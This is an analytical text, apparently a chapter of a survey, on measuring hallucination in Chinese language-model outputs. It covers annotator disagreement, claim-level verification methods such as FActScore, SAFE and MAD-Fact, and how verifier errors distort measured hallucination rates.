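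Unlike adding categories, dividing a summary into sentences can make each judgement easier, which is why the FRANK researchers did it. But annotators often disagree when they have to choose the boundaries themselves. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* reports that 80% to 86% of the characters labelled as hallucinated in SHEEP, depending on the language, had been marked by only one of three annotators. These figures imply that when one annotator marked a character, a given other annotator also marked it in only 12% to 43% of cases.

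A majority vote would delete most of those marks. Vázquez and colleagues keep them in Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 edition of a competition in which teams built software to find errors. It covered answers to questions in several languages, including Chinese. If one of three annotators marked a character, its label is 0.33, and the teams' programs must predict such values. The organisers also found high disagreement about which words were hallucinated. UHGEval's labels record only "reasonable" or "unreasonable", so nobody can tell a word that every journalist would reject from one they would disagree about.

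Even when a dataset keeps annotators' disagreements, the organisers must decide how to score them. One of the competition's measures, the overlap between predicted and marked text, counts a character as hallucinated if even one annotator marked it. As a result, most of the text a program must find to score well on this measure was marked by only one of three annotators.

SHEEP's annotators often marked different words, which is one more reason to trust UHGEval's labels for whole continuations more than its labels for single keywords. The sentence and selective tests use the whole-continuation labels.

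A simple calculation shows how much wrong labels could have changed the 2023 results. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of a will score

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e.

If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a model that scored 70% on the keyword test would have a true accuracy of 75%. Most of the Chinese models scored about 53%. For a model with a true accuracy of 75% to score that low, 44% of the labels would have to be wrong. Random errors on that scale are very unlikely after a check by trained journalists, so the low scores probably reflect the models and the closed-book task. The calculation doesn't apply to GPT4-0613, because errors in the labels it proposed wouldn't be independent of its own answers.

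## Checking long Chinese answers automatically against outside sources

Software can check a text against an encyclopaedia or web search results, rather than against a single reference article as UHGEval did. In most such systems, a language model first splits the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one checkable fact, and drops anything that can't be checked, such as opinions and advice. The system then searches for evidence on each remaining claim, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it. The text's score is the share of these claims that are supported.

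This method needs no reference text or new human labels, so researchers can apply it to anything a model writes. But every mistake in the search or the judging directly affects the score.

### From biographies to the open web

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three systems write biographies of 183 people and checked the results against English Wikipedia. They chose atomic claims as the unit because whole sentences were too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score of one answer is

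claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the answer,

and a model's FActScore is the average over its answers, leaving out refusals. When people did the checking, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%.

The formula weights every claim equally and assumes that the source never contradicts itself. Like keyword precision, it doesn't penalise a model for writing less. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the number of claims per answer with the score.

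Human checking cost $4 per biography because each contained 26 to 41 claims. Min and colleagues therefore wrote a program that retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and has a language model judge each claim against them. When ChatGPT judged InstructGPT's claims without the passages, it marked 82.1% as supported, almost twice the share that human checkers did. At least one version of the program that used the passages came within two points of the human score for each system.

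A checker can estimate a system's average score accurately while misjudging many individual claims, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. The version that missed ChatGPT's score by only 0.4 points had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 70.5% at identifying unsupported claims. A coin toss, which gives every system 50%, would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points.

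SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with web search. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of claims and was right in 76% of 100 sampled disagreements. If that sample was typical, SAFE was right and the crowd wrong on about 21% of all claims, while the reverse happened on at most 7%. SAFE would then be more accurate than the crowd workers, but its accuracy would be at most about 93%, and lower if the two sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict.

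Later systems refine individual steps. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that FActScore's way of extracting claims suits only biographies, whereas VeriScore, from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims and takes neighbouring sentences into account. Other systems run fewer searches. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims by the person or thing they concern, has the model rate its confidence in each, and searches only for groups that contain a claim of medium or low confidence. The model's mistakes therefore go unchecked in groups where it is highly confident about every claim.

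### Long Chinese questions and a jury of models

Ning and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied these ideas to Chinese in October 2025. Their benchmark, LongHalluQA, has 2,746 questions that call for long answers, expanded from the short-answer questions of HalluQA and Chinese SimpleQA. For each original question, a language model searched the web for related facts, and DeepSeek-V3 removed those on which sources disagreed. A model turned the remaining facts into follow-up questions and merged one to three of these questions with the original. For example, a question about China's largest ethnic minority now includes a part about what is distinctive about that people's culture. Two reviewers removed faulty questions and kept about 86%.

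To check the answers, Ning and colleagues built MAD-Fact, short for multi-agent debate. One model splits an answer into claims. Three more act as a jury, with roles such as critic, scientist or news author. They discuss each claim over two rounds, searching the web when unsure, and decide by majority. One claim was that the Arctic Ocean covers "about 14.05 million square kilometers", while the search results gave 14.06 to 14.09 million. The model in the critic's role rejected the claim twice, and the other two accepted it.

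Verdicts on such borderline cases also depend on how strictly a judge reads the answer. In another of the paper's examples, an answer says the Zhuang population exceeds 18 million. Ning and colleagues mark this as false because the correct answer is "exceeds 19 million". But a population above 19 million also exceeds 18 million, so the claim is out of date but still true.

The debate seems to help. On BingCheck, an English test set, the F1 on false claims fell from 0.73 to 0.64 without the debate, and to 0.57 without web search. A jury of three models from different companies did slightly worse than a jury of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, because one model's errors more often led the others to wrong answers.

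MAD-Fact also weights claims by importance. Three strong models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) answer the same question, and a claim gets a weight of 4 if all three make it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. For example, an answer might contain one claim of weight 4 and three of weight 2. If one of the weight-2 claims is false, weighted precision is 8/10, or 80%. If the weight-4 claim is false, it is 6/10, or 60%. Without weights, precision would be 75% in both cases. Weighted recall compares the answer's true claims with all the claims the three models made, and F1 combines precision and recall.

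Ning and colleagues tested nine models on 250 of the questions.

| Model | Weighted precision | Weighted recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 75.9% | 51.1% | 59.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 82.3% | 44.7% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 36.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.7% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 80.6% | 34.6% | 45.2% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 81.9% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 78.7% | 36.0% | 43.1% |
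| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 29.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 19.5% | 29.4% |

The paper concludes that Chinese models have a clear advantage in Chinese. They do take the first four places on F1, but that ranking mostly reflects how much the answers cover. QwQ-32B comes first although its precision is the second lowest. Precision, the measure that bears on hallucination, varies by only 6.5 points, and GPT-4-Turbo is less than two points behind Doubao. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 250 answers has a standard error of 1.3 points, so most of the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 also helped to select the questions, though it was instructed to look beyond what was easy for it.

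As evidence that the weighted score works, Ning and colleagues report a correlation of r = 0.701 with human ratings (p = 0.036). Two people with undergraduate degrees rated the models' answers to 50 questions. The p-value shows that the calculation didn't use 50 data points, because for n pairs

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²),

and n = 50 would give a t of 6.8 and a p-value far below 0.001. With n = 9, t is 2.60 and p is 0.036. The correlation therefore almost certainly compares nine averages, one per model, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The 50 questions also came from LongFact, an English benchmark, so the result is no evidence about Chinese.

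### How accurate the verifiers are in Chinese

Ning and colleagues tested the verdicts in Chinese, using one statement by a model from each of the 125 items in ChineseFactEval. They compared MAD-Fact with SAFE and with FIRE, which searches only when its confidence is low. The three MAD-Fact versions that use GPT-4o differ in their rules for searching and debating.

| Verifier | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | F1 on true claims | F1 on false claims |
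|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 72% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 73% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| MAD-Fact, GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 76% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o | 85% | 72% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o | 83% | 70% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| MAD-Fact, GPT-4o, free debate | 83% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| MAD-Fact, GPT-4o, compulsory search | 83% | 71% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| MAD-Fact, GPT-4o, adaptive | 87% | 64% | 0.84 | 0.64 |

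For FIRE with GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports an F1 of 0.74 on true claims, but the precision and recall listed beside it give 0.84. With that correction, all eight versions score between 0.84 and 0.86 on true claims and between 0.64 and 0.71 on false ones. These differences are too small to rank the verifiers on 125 claims.

The gap between the two F1 columns may be due more to the test set than to the verifiers. F1 is usually lower for the rarer kind of claim, because misclassified claims of the common kind then make up a larger share of those labelled as the rare kind. Ning and colleagues list 70 true and 55 false claims. With those counts, MAD-Fact on GPT-4o-mini would have accepted about 57 true claims and 13 false ones, giving a precision of 81% on true claims, but the paper reports 89%. The published figures fit a set with roughly 88 true and 37 false claims. For the four English test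 sets, MAD-Fact's figures do match the stated counts. If the Chinese counts and the shares of claims accepted and rejected are all correct, the F1 scores should be about 0.82 for true claims and 0.76 for false ones, which removes most of the gap.

MAD-Fact did about as well on these Chinese claims as on the English ones, where its F1 on false claims with GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. So this test gives no evidence that Chinese claims are harder to verify, at least when they come from general-knowledge questions.

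### What verifier errors do to a hallucination rate

Even a verifier that is right about four times out of five can give a misleading hallucination rate. MAD-Fact with GPT-4o-mini, the version that scored the nine models, rejected 76% of false claims and wrongly rejected 18% of true ones. If a share h of a model's claims is really false, the verifier will report

measured rate = 0.76 × h + 0.18 × (1 − h).

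| Claims really false | False claims caught | True claims wrongly rejected | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 16.2% | 23.8% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 29.6% |
| 40% | 30.4% | 10.8% | 41.2% |

A model that never hallucinates would appear to get 18% of its claims wrong. For a model with a true rate of 10%, the measured rate is more than twice as high, and only a third of the rejected claims are really false. Measured differences between models are also smaller than the true ones. For example, models with true rates of 10% and 20% appear only 5.8 points apart. The ranking stays the same as long as the verifier has the same error rates for every model.

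Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the principle, which is to have people label a calibration sample, measure how often the judge is right on correct and on incorrect answers, and adjust the score accordingly. Here the adjustment is

h = (measured rate − 0.18) ÷ 0.58.

The LongHalluQA results use weighted claims, so the formula applies to them only roughly. GPT-3.5-Turbo's precision of 75.8% gives a measured rate of 24.2%, which the formula corrects to about 11%. Doubao's measured rate of 17.7% corrects to slightly less than zero, which is impossible.

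One reason is that 125 claims are too few for a reliable correction. With 70 true claims, the 18% has a margin of error of plus or minus about 9 points. If the verifier really rejects only 9% of true claims, GPT-3.5-Turbo's corrected rate is 23% instead of 11%. The claims in the test may also be harder to judge than those in an ordinary answer. Either way, the nine precision scores can't show how much these models hallucinate in Chinese.

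### When more evidence lowers the score

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, tested FActScore's method in Chinese on claims that people had already checked. They used a language model to translate Min and colleagues' claims and the supporting Wikipedia pages, then had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judge the claims. It accepted 53.9% of them, while the human judges accepted 61.7%. Because the evidence was translated too, a shortage of Chinese sources can't explain the difference, but translation errors or the small size of the judging model might.

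GPT-5 and two small models then wrote about rivers, natural disasters and car models in both languages. The Chinese texts covered only subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page. The checker used either the subject's own page or that page plus the results of a Wikipedia search. The table shows the share of GPT-5's claims that the checker accepted.

| Subject | English, own page | English, with search | Chinese, own page | Chinese, with search |
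|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 55% | 56% | 38% | 20% |
| Disasters | 66% | 63% | 40% | 18% |
| Cars | 67% | 61% | 42% | 30% |

GPT-5's Chinese score for disasters fell by more than half when search results were added, although its answers hadn't changed, so the drop came entirely from the checker. The judge receives only the five highest-ranked paragraphs, and Braslavski and colleagues suspect that poor ranking in Chinese replaces useful paragraphs with irrelevant ones. Min and colleagues had found a similar weakness in English. They examined 30 wrong verdicts by their best judge of individual claims, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence.

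More evidence can also help. With only the page on Tropical Storm Edouard, the checker rejected GPT-5's claim that the storm brought heavy rainfall, but it accepted the claim after a search. For the least-known rivers, search results raised GPT-5's English score from 50% to 53% but lowered its Chinese score from 35% to 15%.

Judges can reject too much in English as well as in Chinese. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, found that models tend towards "over-criticism", and that they still did so when the texts were translated into English. Translation did raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 0.62 to 0.67, so the language made some difference.

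### Whether the method would work on news continuations

The fabricated sentence in the Alba Berlin story contains at least three atomic claims, and a web search would treat them very differently.

| Claim | What a search might find | Fair verdict |
|---|---|---|
| John Cummings is Alba Berlin's head coach | Reports naming Saša Obradović | Contradicted |
| The coach called the ranking less than ideal | Probably nothing | Unknown |
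| The coach promised that the team would fight for every match | Probably nothing | Unknown |

For the first claim, web search improves on UHGEval's reference text, and it would also credit a continuation that named Obradović, which keyword precision does not. But the other two claims are more typical of invented news. No source records everything that a coach, an official at a county food fair, or a witness to a road accident has not said.

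A claim's absence from outside sources is sometimes good evidence that it is false. Min and colleagues counted absence against a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions it. This is reasonable because cast lists are fairly complete. Coverage of local events is incomplete, so a true remark that only one reporter heard may be as hard to find as an invented one. FActScore and MAD-Fact have only two labels, so in practice both remarks would probably be labeled unsupported or false.

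Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, do the opposite and count doubtful claims as true. They checked four models' answers to 3,135 prompts on politics and current events, and their experts called a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it. Under this rule, the coach's promise and most invented quotations would count as true. The two rules could therefore produce very different hallucination rates for the same news continuations.

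The experts often disagreed, even with a clear rule. Krippendorff's α was 0.39 on the test claims, near the bottom of the range for human labellers in other projects. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and people can reasonably differ on how many states count as "most". The automatic judge, which combines GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with web search, reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 and tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted.

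| Model (May 2026) | Claims per answer | Claims judged false | Answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |

GPT-5.5 has by far the best result and is also part of the judge, much as GPT-4 was both a labeller and one of the models tested in UHGEval. GPT-5.5 may simply make fewer errors, but a judge is also likely to accept mistakes it would make itself. Checking the same claims with a judge from another company would help show whether this bias affected the result.

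The NewsBench figures also show that a verifier's test results can transfer badly to ordinary text. About 20% of the test claims were false, and the judge rejected roughly a quarter of the true ones, as calculated from the published averages. In the full run, however, it rejected at most 4.3% of any model's claims, true and false together. The test claims must have been much harder than typical ones. If the 125 Chinese claims were also harder than typical ones, MAD-Fact's false alarm rate on LongHalluQA was below 18%, and the correction above subtracts too much.

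UHGEval's data offer a better way to calibrate a verifier for Chinese news. Every item includes the reporter's real continuation, which researchers could split into claims and run through the verifier. Apart from the occasional reporting error, every rejected claim would be a false alarm. Researchers would have to block the original article and its copies from the search results, or the verifier would find the reference text. They would also have to limit the search to pages from before the article or shortly after it, because some facts, such as who coaches a club, may have changed since.

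MAD-Fact's importance weights would not work here, because they depend on what appears in three other models' answers, and those models wouldn't have the reporter's facts either. A third label for claims with no evidence either way would be more useful. The sentence about Cummings would then have one contradicted claim and two unknown ones, and an editor would know to correct the name and ask where the quotation came from.
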